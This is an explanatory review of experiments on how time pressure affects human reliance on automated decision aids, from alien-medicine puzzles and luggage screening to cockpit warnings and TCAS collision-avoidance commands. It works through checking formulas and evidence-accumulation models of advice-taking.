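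It is also unclear how much of the over-reliance was uncritical acceptance. About half of the recommendations that counted as bad were for a medicine that worked but was not the best. A participant who checked that such a medicine matched the alien's symptoms and then accepted it still counted as over-reliant. Swaroop and colleagues included these recommendations partly because people can verify them easily and so accept them more readily. If participants had accepted all of these and no medicines that didn't work, the over-reliance rate would have been about 0.50. The hurried advice-first group had a higher rate, so its members must have accepted some medicines that didn't work, but part of the increase may come from people who checked the recommendation and didn't look for anything better.

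Some of it may also come from people who would have made the same mistake as the aid without seeing its advice. An advice-first design can't identify these cases because it doesn't record what people would have answered before they saw the advice. The group without an aid could have provided a baseline for how often people choose the medicine the aid would have recommended, but the researchers report only that group's speed and score.

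Participants were also supposed to treat as many aliens as possible, and the hurried advice-first group did best at this. At 41 seconds per puzzle, a person in that group would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points. The equivalent figures are 16 puzzles and 12 points without timers, and 22 puzzles and 17 points for advice-second with timers. Time pressure lowered the score per puzzle by only 0.03 in the advice-first group, compared with 0.15 for people without an aid. The hurried advice-first group worked faster but over-relied on the aid more, and whether that trade-off was acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong prescription does.

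The mixed group's results show that how often people see advice can also matter. Without timers, people in this group over-relied on advice that came first more than people who always saw the advice first did. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, in which people make more use of advice that is sometimes missing. The effect did not appear under time pressure. Over-reliance in the mixed group was already high without timers, and adding them made no clear difference. An experimenter who tested only this arrangement might have concluded that deadlines are harmless, or even helpful.

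Participants varied widely around these averages. Those who over-relied on the advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, with or without timers. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, the more over-reliant half scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came second, though they took longer that way. The less over-reliant half did about equally well either way and was faster with the advice first. Making people give their own answer first may therefore help mainly those who would otherwise over-rely on the advice.

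### Advice before or after inspecting the luggage

Rieger and Manzey varied when the advice appeared across two luggage-screening experiments. In the first, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the X-ray image, and in the second it did so after the inspection but before their final decision. Participants had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds for others. They worked either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one.

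The shorter time reduced performance for people without an aid, but for people with one it did so only when the advice came before their own assessment. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. Neither order made people perform better under time pressure than without it.

Later papers disagree about this study's findings on reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on a system when time is critical. Salatino and colleagues cite it as evidence of over-reliance, saying that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. The study's abstract supports neither claim, because it reports how well people performed, not how often they followed the aid.

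Performance provides some indirect evidence of reliance. If hurried people had relied more on a highly reliable aid, it should have made up for some of the accuracy they lost by looking for less time. That didn't happen when the advice came first, so that experiment shows no sign of increased reliance. Each participant worked under both time limits, so carry-over between them could have hidden an increase. But carry-over can't explain why Rieger and colleagues found no increase in their own advice-first luggage experiment, where separate groups had 5 and 10 seconds.

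The results with advice second could mean that people gave the advice more weight when hurried, but they could also occur if the weight stayed the same. In the invented example from the previous section, the deadline reduces the person's accuracy only half as much with the aid as without it, even though they are just as willing to switch. The remaining loss could be too small for an experiment to detect.

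The luggage and alien experiments seem to conflict on the effect of advice that comes first. In the alien task, it increased over-reliance under time pressure and almost prevented the drop in scores, while in the luggage task it did not reduce the deadline's effect. This may be because accepting the advice saved much more time in the alien task. It spared participants up to a minute of laborious reasoning and let them move on to the next patient, whereas luggage screeners saved a few seconds of looking at a picture. If this is right, uncritical acceptance depends as much on how tedious the advice is to check as on how short the deadline is.

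Some aids in public use show their advice first, and staff never have to give an independent judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prison inmates will reoffend. Staff see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. This figure does not show how much they rely on the system, because they do not record what they would have concluded without it.

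### Less time to look or less time to reconsider

In an advice-second design, a researcher can shorten the time participants have before giving their own answer, or the time they then have to weigh the AI's suggestion. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, called these observation time and final decision time. They varied the two separately in a spatial reasoning task and a task in which participants estimated a count.

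Swaroop and colleagues report that less observation time did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, because the effect depended on the task. They also report that less time for the final decision usually reduced reliance, contrary to the common worry that time pressure increases it. Participants tended to keep their initial answers.

Time pressure probably has opposite effects at the two stages. Having less time to look makes a person's first answer worse, which gives them more reason to switch, as in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. A shorter final stage gives them less time to take in the suggestion and compare it with their own view, so they are more likely to keep their first answer. Swaroop and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 for the revision, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out in their advice-second group. They did not test the stages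 separately, and they think the result depends on how much pressure people were under in each.

Perhaps people who are short of time tend to keep whichever answer they already have in mind. That is often the aid's answer when the advice comes first, and their own when it comes second, which would explain why a deadline can increase reliance in one design and reduce it in the other. This explanation doesn't fit the luggage experiments, in which the advice came first and hurried people showed no sign of relying on it more. It also leaves open whether the favoured answer is any good. A person who keeps a hasty first judgment because there is no time to consider better advice is under-relying on the aid, which can be just as harmful as over-relying on it.

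### Does extra time loosen an anchor?

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. Rastogi and colleagues reasoned that adjusting away from an aid's answer takes effort, so people should adjust more when they have more time. Their 47 participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. A statistical model's prediction appeared alongside the facts. The researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate, although only 58.3% of the predictions they went on to see were correct.

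Each person did nine cases at each of the four time limits and could not move on until the time ran out, so answering quickly brought no reward. In every set of nine, the researchers reversed two correct predictions on cases of medium difficulty, where participants should have known enough to notice. Participants rejected 48% of these planted errors with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

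Participants rejected only about 10% of the 28 predictions that the researchers had left alone, whatever the time limit. Even at 10 seconds, they rejected planted errors almost five times as often, so they were not accepting advice blindly. But the planted errors were unusually easy to catch. The model's accuracy figure implies that seven of the 28 unaltered predictions were also wrong. Even if participants had rejected only wrong predictions among those 28, they would have caught only about 40% of the model's own errors. Extra time did not noticeably help them catch these errors, probably because they had no more information about those cases than the model had.

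The experiment had no group without the aid. People given 10 seconds may not have had time to read all ten facts, so they might have made more mistakes even without a prediction to anchor them. The result shows that extra time helps people catch some errors, but not that it does so by weakening an anchor.

A second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without the model. Here participants could see three useful facts that the model lacked. Among the groups with the model, some had the same time limit for every case, some had a random mixture of long and short limits, and others had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. This last arrangement is selective checking, with the researchers deciding what to check.

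This schedule did little by itself. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, people with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. People who worked for 25 seconds without the model were right 61.8% of the time. With equal time, accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower among people who saw the wrong prediction, a far larger difference than the 1.1 points between the two schedules.

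Accuracy on these cases rose to 43.8% in a group that had the same schedule and also saw whether the model's confidence was low or high. No group saw the confidence label without the schedule, so the label may have caused the whole improvement. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, with or without the model.

People on the confidence-based schedule without the label had only 10 seconds for the high-confidence cases, yet they agreed with the model less often than the groups that averaged 17.5 seconds (84% of the time, compared with about 88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that participants had come to distrust the model because they had spent most of their time on the cases it handled badly. A schedule of deadlines can affect the view people form of an aid as they use it.

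### How the design can decide the result

Researchers are most likely to find that time pressure increases reliance when they show the advice first, make it laborious to check, let people move on once they accept it, and put timed and untimed work in separate groups. Cutting only the time for revising an answer is more likely to show that time pressure reduces reliance. Alternating timed and untimed blocks may produce no visible effect. Each design resembles some real situation, so none is wrong, but a general claim that hurried people rely more on machines should hold in more than one of them.

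Some researchers treat it as settled that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* cites "robust evidence" for this claim, including the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, and uses it to validate a new measure of reliance. The measure passes if it gives higher scores to programmers given 1 hour than to those given 4. This test is reasonable if the claim is true for that kind of work. But if researchers accept the measure because its scores rise under time pressure, those scores aren't independent evidence for the claim.

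To find selective checking, an experiment would have to make it possible and worthwhile by giving people a single time budget to divide among many cases and keeping the evidence available after the advice arrives. It would also have to record what people check. The alien experiment used a single budget but didn't record checking. The luggage experiment with the mouse window did record it, but gave each bag a separate countdown.

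## Working out when following the aid is the better choice

Even when an experiment shows that hurried people follow an aid more often, they may be right to do so. That depends on how good the aid is and how well they can check its advice in the time they have.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a person checks a recommendation against the evidence, then keeps or overturns it. Let r be the aid's reliability, c the chance that the person overturns a wrong recommendation, and f the chance that they overturn a correct one. If there are only two possible answers, overturning a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer.

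Accepting everything gives the aid-alone baseline, r. Checking everything rescues a share c of the wrong recommendations and spoils a share f of the correct ones, so:

change in accuracy from checking = (1 − r)c − rf

Three invented cases show how the result can change sign.

| | Aid reliability (r) | Errors caught (c) | Correct advice overturned (f) | Accuracy when accepting everything | Accuracy when checking everything |
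|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid, ample time | 95% | 80% | 2% | 95% | 97% |
| Good aid, short deadline | 95% | 50% | 10% | 95% | 88% |
| Weak aid, short deadline | 70% | 50% | 10% | 70% | 78% |

With ample time, checking the good aid raises accuracy by about two percentage points. Under the deadline, checking lowers it by seven, because hurried people miss more real errors and also see problems that aren't there. The good aid is right 19 times out of 20, so they have far more chances to reject a correct answer than to miss a wrong one. The weak aid makes enough mistakes that even a poor check raises accuracy by eight points.

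Checking breaks even when r equals c / (c + f), which is about 98% with ample time and 83% under the deadline. If an aid's r falls between those figures, people should check its answer when they have ample time and accept it under the deadline. An observer would see their reliance rise under pressure and might call it automation bias, although they had made the better choice both times.

### Unequal costs

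The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If accepting a wrong recommendation does harm A and overturning a correct one does harm B, checking is worthwhile when (1 − r)cA is greater than rfB. Checking the good aid under the deadline is therefore worthwhile only if A is more than 3.8 times B.

The relative harm of missed weapons and needless searches can also affect which recommendations are worth checking. In the luggage experiment with the mouse window, for example, 29 of the 37 red signals and 22 of the 23 green signals in a block were correct. If a hurried screener's checks were as accurate as those in the table (c = 0.5, f = 0.1), checking every red signal would prevent four needless searches but let 2.9 weapons through. Checking every green signal would find half a weapon, on average, and cause 2.2 needless searches.

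If a missed weapon and a needless search are equally bad, the screener should check the red signals and accept the green ones. If a missed weapon is ten times as bad, the screener should check the green signals and accept the red ones, because a hasty check of a red signal might lead them to dismiss a real threat. When a missed weapon is between about 1.4 and 4.4 times as bad, checking either colour does more harm than good.

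### Good choices with bad outcomes

A person who accepts every recommendation from a 95% reliable aid will accept wrong advice in 5% of cases. Each of those acceptances counts as over-reliance, even if checking would have produced more mistakes overall. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person defers whenever the aid can be expected to do better than they would. It argues against grading by outcome because the same decision can then count as appropriate or inappropriate depending on luck.

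Judging people by whether deferring to the aid was the better strategy is fairer than judging them by whether the aid turned out to be right, but it is harder to do. A researcher can check the answer key to see whether a recommendation was wrong. To decide whether someone should have deferred, the researcher has to estimate how well that person would have done alone on that kind of case with that much time. The person has to make the same estimate during the task.

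The better choice also depends on effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the problem alone, which takes time or mental effort, represented by λ. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, this person accepts the recommendation whenever solving the problem would raise the chance of being right by no more than λ. They may therefore defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. This is rational for them but not necessarily good for their employer or patient, so the paper proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions to align their interests.

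When one deadline covers many cases, time spent checking one case also leaves less for the others. Suppose someone has ten minutes and a long queue of cases, and can accept a recommendation in 5 seconds or check it in 25. With the good aid and careful checks, accepting everything gives 114 right answers and six wrong ones, while checking everything gives about 23 right answers and fewer than one wrong. The better choice depends on whether six mistakes would do more harm than leaving 96 cases unanswered.

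### Trading effort against accuracy

The idea that people choose how to decide by weighing effort against accuracy is older than these aids. Payne and colleagues measured the effort of each method by counting its elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. They then ran ten methods on thousands of computer-generated choices, with either no limit on steps or a maximum of 50, 100 or 150. On their accuracy scale, choosing at random scored 0, and the most thorough method, which weighs every feature of every option, scored 1 when it had no limit.

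The thorough method did badly under the tightest time limit. In one type of problem its score fell to about 0.2, because time ran out when it had examined some options in detail and others not at all. Elimination by aspects, a simpler method, discards every option that falls short on the most important feature, then does the same for the next feature until one option is left. Its average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and under the tightest limit it was the most accurate method in three of the four types of problem.

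People made similar adjustments. Sixteen students chose among gambles on a screen, moving the mouse over boxes to reveal the payoffs and probabilities. With a 15-second limit they opened about 17 boxes per choice, compared with 35 without a limit, and spent less time on each. They also concentrated on the most likely outcome and more often compared the gambles one feature at a time. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, mostly just worked faster. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then become selective, and change their method only when neither is enough.

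The 15-second limit lowered accuracy in the first half of the session, but by the second half people did about as well with the limit as without it. They apparently needed practice to find a method that suited the deadline.

Following an aid resembles the simplest of these methods, the lexicographic rule, which picks the option that is best on the most important feature. The aid's recommendation takes the place of that feature. *When time is money* studied choices where delay itself was costly. It found that the rule was very attractive in simulations and that people generally adapted to the cost of delay, though they sometimes failed to. However, neither study included an aid, and an aid differs from an ordinary feature because a user may not know how good the aid is.

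*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) applies the same reasoning to AI advice and treats over-reliance as a strategic choice rather than an inevitable weakness. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if engaging with the task then takes less effort, which may be why many explanations have failed to reduce it. A deadline that leaves no time to read the explanation would presumably cancel this benefit.

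### Target detection under time pressure

People with enough time often follow good aids too little. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people shift their response criterion towards the aid's diagnosis, but by less than is optimal. If so, pushing them further towards the aid could improve their results, and Stephen Rice and colleagues at New Mexico State University proposed that time pressure might do this.

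The group published *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* in 2008. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues reported the drone experiment described earlier, in which time pressure made people depend more on the aid. Results improved when the aid was highly reliable, so they suggested that time pressure might be a way of "eradicating the problem of under-dependence" on very good aids.

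*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) compares the results of a related 2009 experiment with how well the aid would have done alone. People who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Hurried people tended to follow the aid, and did as well as it would have done or better. Accepting every recommendation can only match the aid's performance, so people who did better must have caught some of its errors without overturning too many of its correct answers.

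People may keep complying with an aid after the time pressure has gone. *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 72 students completed two sessions with a 95% reliable aid. Each session was either speeded or unspeeded, giving four possible orders. Students who began with a speeded session did just as well in the second session whether or not it was speeded, and they kept complying even when they had more time to overrule the aid. The researchers conclude that participants had found compliance beneficial.

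That conclusion fits the effort-accuracy account, since people who have found a low-effort method that works have little reason to drop it. It also fits habit. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by making the aid less reliable in the second session, because people who had learned when following the aid is worthwhile should then start checking again. In the invented example, careful checks with ample time raise accuracy by only two points when the aid is 95% reliable but by almost 23 points when it is 70% reliable, so following the aid out of habit would lose much more accuracy with the less reliable aid.

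*Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012) proposes another explanation for the gains, which is that following the aid makes people more consistent. It uses Potential Performance Theory, which separates errors caused by a poor strategy from errors caused by applying a strategy inconsistently. *The harder the task the more inconsistent the performance* applied the same method to three visual search tasks that varied the number of items, the contrast and the background clutter, and found that most of the performance loss on harder versions came from inconsistency.

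Following a good aid consistently can matter a great deal. Someone who overrules a 95% reliable aid at random on 20% of trials will be right 77% of the time. If a deadline cuts these overrides to 5% of trials, accuracy rises to 90.5%, although the person has become no better at spotting the aid's errors. Random overriding means that c and f are equal in the formula, and it always lowers accuracy if the aid is right more than half the time.

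### Does time pressure cure under-reliance?

The proposal does not work as a general remedy, because the group's own evidence shows that time pressure made results worse when the aid was unreliable. If a deadline works by making people comply more, they will also comply more with bad aids. It could be useful only where someone has already established that the aid is better than its users, and that person could instead tell the users so or let the aid decide.

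Tunstall and Rice found that, even with good aids, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find than when they were difficult. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that people catch most of the aid's errors on easy targets and rarely overturn its correct answers, so they have little to gain if they stop checking. The group published a follow-up in 2014, *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*.

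Other researchers did not find the benefit, as in the two luggage experiments by Rieger and Manzey. Results are also mixed in research that doesn't involve aids. *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) reports four comparisons in which people learned to predict one of two outcomes from a cue. Time pressure improved performance in one, by making people choose the more likely outcome more often. It left performance unchanged in two and harmed it in the other.

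These results may be compatible, because a deadline can reduce both the number of checks and their quality. If a person checks only a share q of the recommendations, chosen at random, their accuracy is:

accuracy = r + q[(1 − r)c − rf]

Suppose an aid is 95% reliable, and a person with enough time checks every recommendation, catching 60% of the aid's errors but overturning 10% of its correct answers. Their accuracy is 88.5%. Now suppose that under a deadline their checks catch only 50% of errors and overturn 15% of correct answers. If they check only 30% of recommendations, accuracy rises to 91.5%. If they still check 80%, it falls to about 86%. The same deadline can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how much people keep checking. The drone participants may have been closer to the 30% case and the luggage screeners to the 80% case, but confirming this would require a record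 of what both groups checked.

### How evidence-accumulation models work

The checking formula covers the results of a decision but not how it unfolds over time. Psychologists describe that process with evidence-accumulation models, which they use to explain both which answer people choose and how long they take. The main assumption of these models is that evidence for each answer builds up until one answer has enough.

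In the version that Luke Strickland and colleagues applied to decision aids, each answer has its own accumulator, which works like a tank filling with evidence. On each trial, the tanks start at slightly different random levels and fill at steady rates. The first to reach its threshold determines the answer. The response time is how long that takes, plus a short time to take in the display and press the key.

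Suppose an air traffic controller has to decide whether two aircraft will come too close, which controllers call a conflict. In this case they will, and evidence for "conflict" builds up at 40 units per second, compared with 25 for "no conflict". If both start at zero and the threshold is 100, "conflict" reaches it first, after 2.5 seconds, while "no conflict" would have taken 4 seconds.

An aid that wrongly recommends "no conflict" can affect the race in two ways. Inhibition slows the competing answer. If the rate for "conflict" falls from 40 to 30, the controller still answers correctly but needs 3.3 seconds. Excitation speeds up the answer the aid recommends. If the rate for "no conflict" rises from 25 to 45, that answer wins after 2.2 seconds and the controller makes a mistake.

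The difference between inhibition and excitation matters because only excitation can produce an answer by itself. Someone who ignored the aircraft would have no evidence for either answer, and inhibiting one would not add evidence for the other. Strong excitation could still lead that person to an answer, which would be completely uncritical acceptance of the aid's advice.

### Adviser or trigger

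In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested the model on 24 people, mostly young adults from a university and its research pool. Each made 2,400 decisions about pairs of simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The aid displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside each aircraft while the participant judged the pair.

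Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Overall accuracy with the aid was about 92%, compared with 89% for participants alone and 90% for the aid alone. In the terms of the checking formula, participants caught 73% of the aid's errors and overturned 6% of its correct answers. If the aid had been 95% reliable, the same rates would have made participants two points less accurate than the aid alone.

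Participants took 2.48 seconds on average to overrule wrong advice, compared with 2.02 seconds to answer matching pairs correctly without the aid. Correct advice did not make them noticeably faster. Inhibition predicts this pattern, and in the fitted model it was much stronger than excitation. The researchers conclude that people used the advice in a way that still required them to look at the aircraft.

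The payment scheme encouraged this. Wrongly accepting the aid's advice cost participants nine times as much as wrongly rejecting it, so anyone who followed every recommendation would have earned no bonus. Participants did not know the exact weights, but the instructions warned them that accepting wrong advice would cost substantially more. The researchers acknowledge that people might use an aid differently if the penalty for accepting its mistakes were small or if they knew it performed better than they did.

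People also did not become much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Those who gained the most accuracy from correct advice tended to lose the most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), so people seem to have differed mainly in how much weight they gave the aid.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) later asked, in *Automated decision aids*, whether people treat an aid as an adviser or let it trigger their response. Participants again had to detect conflicts between aircraft, with aids that were 75% or 95% reliable. They mainly treated the 75% aid as an adviser. With the 95% aid, they accumulated evidence directly from the advice, the excitation that the first experiment had barely found. Those who did this more also reported trusting the aid more.

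Relying more on the better aid is sensible according to the checking formula. But people may pay the least attention to the evidence when they follow the most reliable aids, which would make those aids' rare errors the most likely to go unnoticed.

### What the models predict for a shorter deadline

People can respond to a deadline by lowering their thresholds and deciding on less evidence. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual way the models represent the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Lower thresholds make decisions more vulnerable to random noise, but whether they also make people follow an aid more depends on which part of the decision process the advice affects.

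If the advice changes only the filling rates, halving the threshold halves both times and, apart from the extra noise, leaves the winner the same, so the aid gains no influence. If the advice instead gives the recommended answer a head start, lowering the threshold does increase the aid's influence. The person trusts the aid no more than before, but a fixed head start is a larger share of a lower threshold. Suppose the aid wrongly puts "no conflict" 20 units ahead in the example above. With a threshold of 100, "conflict" still wins, in 2.5 seconds against 3.2. With a threshold of 50, "no conflict" wins, in 1.2 seconds against 1.25.

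People who keep their thresholds high are also slow to overrule wrong advice, because of inhibition, so a strict deadline would cut off many of these decisions before they were made. Strickland and colleagues warn that imperfect aids may therefore lose people time when time pressure is high, whereas an aid that worked through excitation could relieve the pressure. Together with the later result, this suggests that a 95% reliable aid might help hurried people but a 75% reliable one might slow them down, which would be broadly in line with the drone experiments.

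Neither aircraft experiment tested these predictions, because the researchers varied the advice but not the deadline. In the first, participants had 8 seconds to answer, usually took about 2, and failed to answer on only 0.17% of trials.

In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, van Rossum (2025) tested this more directly. The 74 participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, with and without time pressure. They received advice that was 60% or 80% accurate and came from either an AI or a human expert. In a related accumulation model, where evidence for one answer counts against the other, advice mainly shifted the starting point. The shift towards agreeing with the advice was stronger when the advice was more accurate and when participants were under time pressure.

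This supports the head-start account, but time pressure did more than magnify a fixed shift. With enough time, people leaned against the AI's 60% accurate advice, which was a mistake because the advice was still right more often than wrong. Time pressure reduced this mistake, but it did not make people rely more on the AI's 80% accurate advice. With human advisers, agreement rose under time pressure only for the better-quality advice.

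Advice may affect the threshold as well. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked people to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. In their first experiment, with 46 participants, people accepted advice labelled as coming from an AI about as often as advice labelled as human, but took 90 milliseconds longer. In their model, the delay reflected a higher threshold, meaning greater caution. A deadline might remove some of that caution, but the experiment included only prompts to hurry at unpredictable moments and did not compare different time limits.

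These studies place the effect of advice in three different parts of the model: the filling rate, the starting point and the threshold. The findings need not conflict, because the tasks and versions of the model differed, but they lead to different expectations about deadlines. Even the better advice in van Rossum's thesis was well below the 95% reliability at which the aircraft participants began to let the aid trigger their answers, so we cannot tell from the thesis whether a deadline would strengthen that tendency.

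## Reading the evidence from cockpits and airport screening

Two of the best-known cockpit experiments can show what pilots do when an automated aid is wrong, but not whether more time would have helped, because all the pilots were under much the same pressure. Pilots would otherwise seem ideal for testing whether a deadline discourages checking. Their warning systems are nearly always right, and in the aircraft-conflict experiments people let the more reliable aid trigger their answers. Pilots also have other instruments to check a warning against, though often little time to do so.

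### A false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on 25 airline pilots who flew simulated trips in a highly automated cockpit. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that showed up only on the instruments.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a false alarm in what appears to be the same experiment. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system then wrongly indicated a fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

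Acting on an unconfirmed fire warning can be reasonable, since ignoring a real fire may do much more harm than shutting down a healthy engine. But these pilots had weighed the risks the other way, so they broke their own rule. The urgency of a fire warning may explain why, but the experiment can't confirm this because nobody received the same warning with plenty of time to investigate.

Pilots also remembered seeing signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that they used these "phantom" memories to justify the shutdown, and suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect. They may have misread the indicators, or never looked at them and formed the memory later. In either case, a record of what pilots checked is much better evidence than their own accounts.

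Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it may simply mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Airliners have two pilots, and Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first misses. In the experiment, 144 students did the gauge-and-map task described earlier, alone or in pairs. They followed an average of 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction didn't either. Participants who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those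 given the normal training. The partner also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have left little attention for the gauges, but a parallel study with pilots found that these errors persisted in two-person crews too.

### Advice about ice

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied a problem in which following wrong advice can be worse than having none. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other may make the stall worse.

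Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than those without an aid when the display was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Inaccurate information did the most harm with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

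The comparison with unaided pilots shows that the wrong advice caused mistakes beyond those due to the difficulty of the approaches. The difference between the displays also fits the view that people check when checking takes little time or effort. A pilot who is told how to respond can act at once, but one who reads only "ice on the tail" still has to work out the response and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should.

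The pilots were under time pressure throughout, because they had to act before the aircraft stalled. The researchers varied when icing began but did not compare hurried pilots with pilots who had ample time, so the command display might have done just as much harm to pilots who had time to think.

### Diagnosis with less time

Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, varied the time pressure on 93 regional airline pilots working through six scenarios. In each scenario, the pilots called up information until they could diagnose a problem and decide what to do. Some scenarios began with information from an automated system and others with information from another source.

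Time pressure strongly impaired pilots' search for information and the accuracy of their diagnoses, especially when some of the information conflicted. According to Mosier, pilots generally responded to such conflicts by taking longer, looking at more information and double-checking more of it. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly and tended to miss relevant information.

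This is the clearest cockpit evidence that a deadline reduces checking, and the reduction was most harmful when pilots most needed to check. They usually discover that an automated warning is wrong because another instrument contradicts it.

The experiment does not support the idea that hurried pilots defer to automation in particular. Whether the first information came from an automated system made no difference to any of the measures, which surprised the researchers. A pilot who stops looking early risks being misled by the first information received, and an error from a colleague may be as dangerous as one from a computer. However, the automated information only presented the problem, so the result may not apply to an aid that recommends a diagnosis or an action.

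Pilots' confidence in a diagnosis was unrelated to its accuracy, and they were more confident when they had looked at less information. This makes selective checking harder, because a person without time to check everything has to sense which conclusions are doubtful. Confidence was a better guide in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, where people who felt unsure were wrong more often.

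### Seconds to avoid a collision

Airliners carry an aid that gives pilots almost no time to check its instructions. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponder signals. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS instructs the crew to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would pass. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The designers assume that pilots begin to respond within five seconds.

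Pilots often do not respond to collision-avoidance commands as the system's designers assumed. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports how pilots responded to commands to climb in the airspace around Boston. They reacted as promptly and firmly as the designers had assumed in only 13% of cases. In 63%, they moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

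These figures give little support to the idea that having only seconds to decide makes professionals obey a machine. They also don't show that the pilots were careless, because the records cover the aircraft's movements but not the pilots' reasons. Many such commands occur when the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and a crew that can see the other aircraft may reasonably rely on what it sees.

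In the worst accident involving conflicting advice, a crew followed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. About 43 seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

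The Tupolev crew relied too little on an aid that was right. They had already begun to follow the controller when TCAS issued its instruction, which fits the suggestion that people with no time to compare two answers keep the one they already have. But they also had reason to obey him because pilots normally follow a controller's instructions. Germany's accident investigators found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Boeing crew followed their aid's instruction, which was safe only as long as the other crew followed theirs.

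In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller. The rule is sensible, because neither crew has time to establish who is right and the two TCAS units have already coordinated their advice. But the rule also makes compliance harder to interpret, since a crew that climbs on command may trust the system or may just be following procedure. Every command comes with only seconds to spare, so there are no unhurried cases for comparison.

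### Five or ten seconds for a bag

Unlike the collision-avoidance records, the airport luggage-screening evidence described earlier comes from an experiment that varied the deadline and recorded how people searched. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the shorter deadline made people rely more on the aid. They attributed this partly to the aid's modest reliability, which gave people little reason to defer to it.

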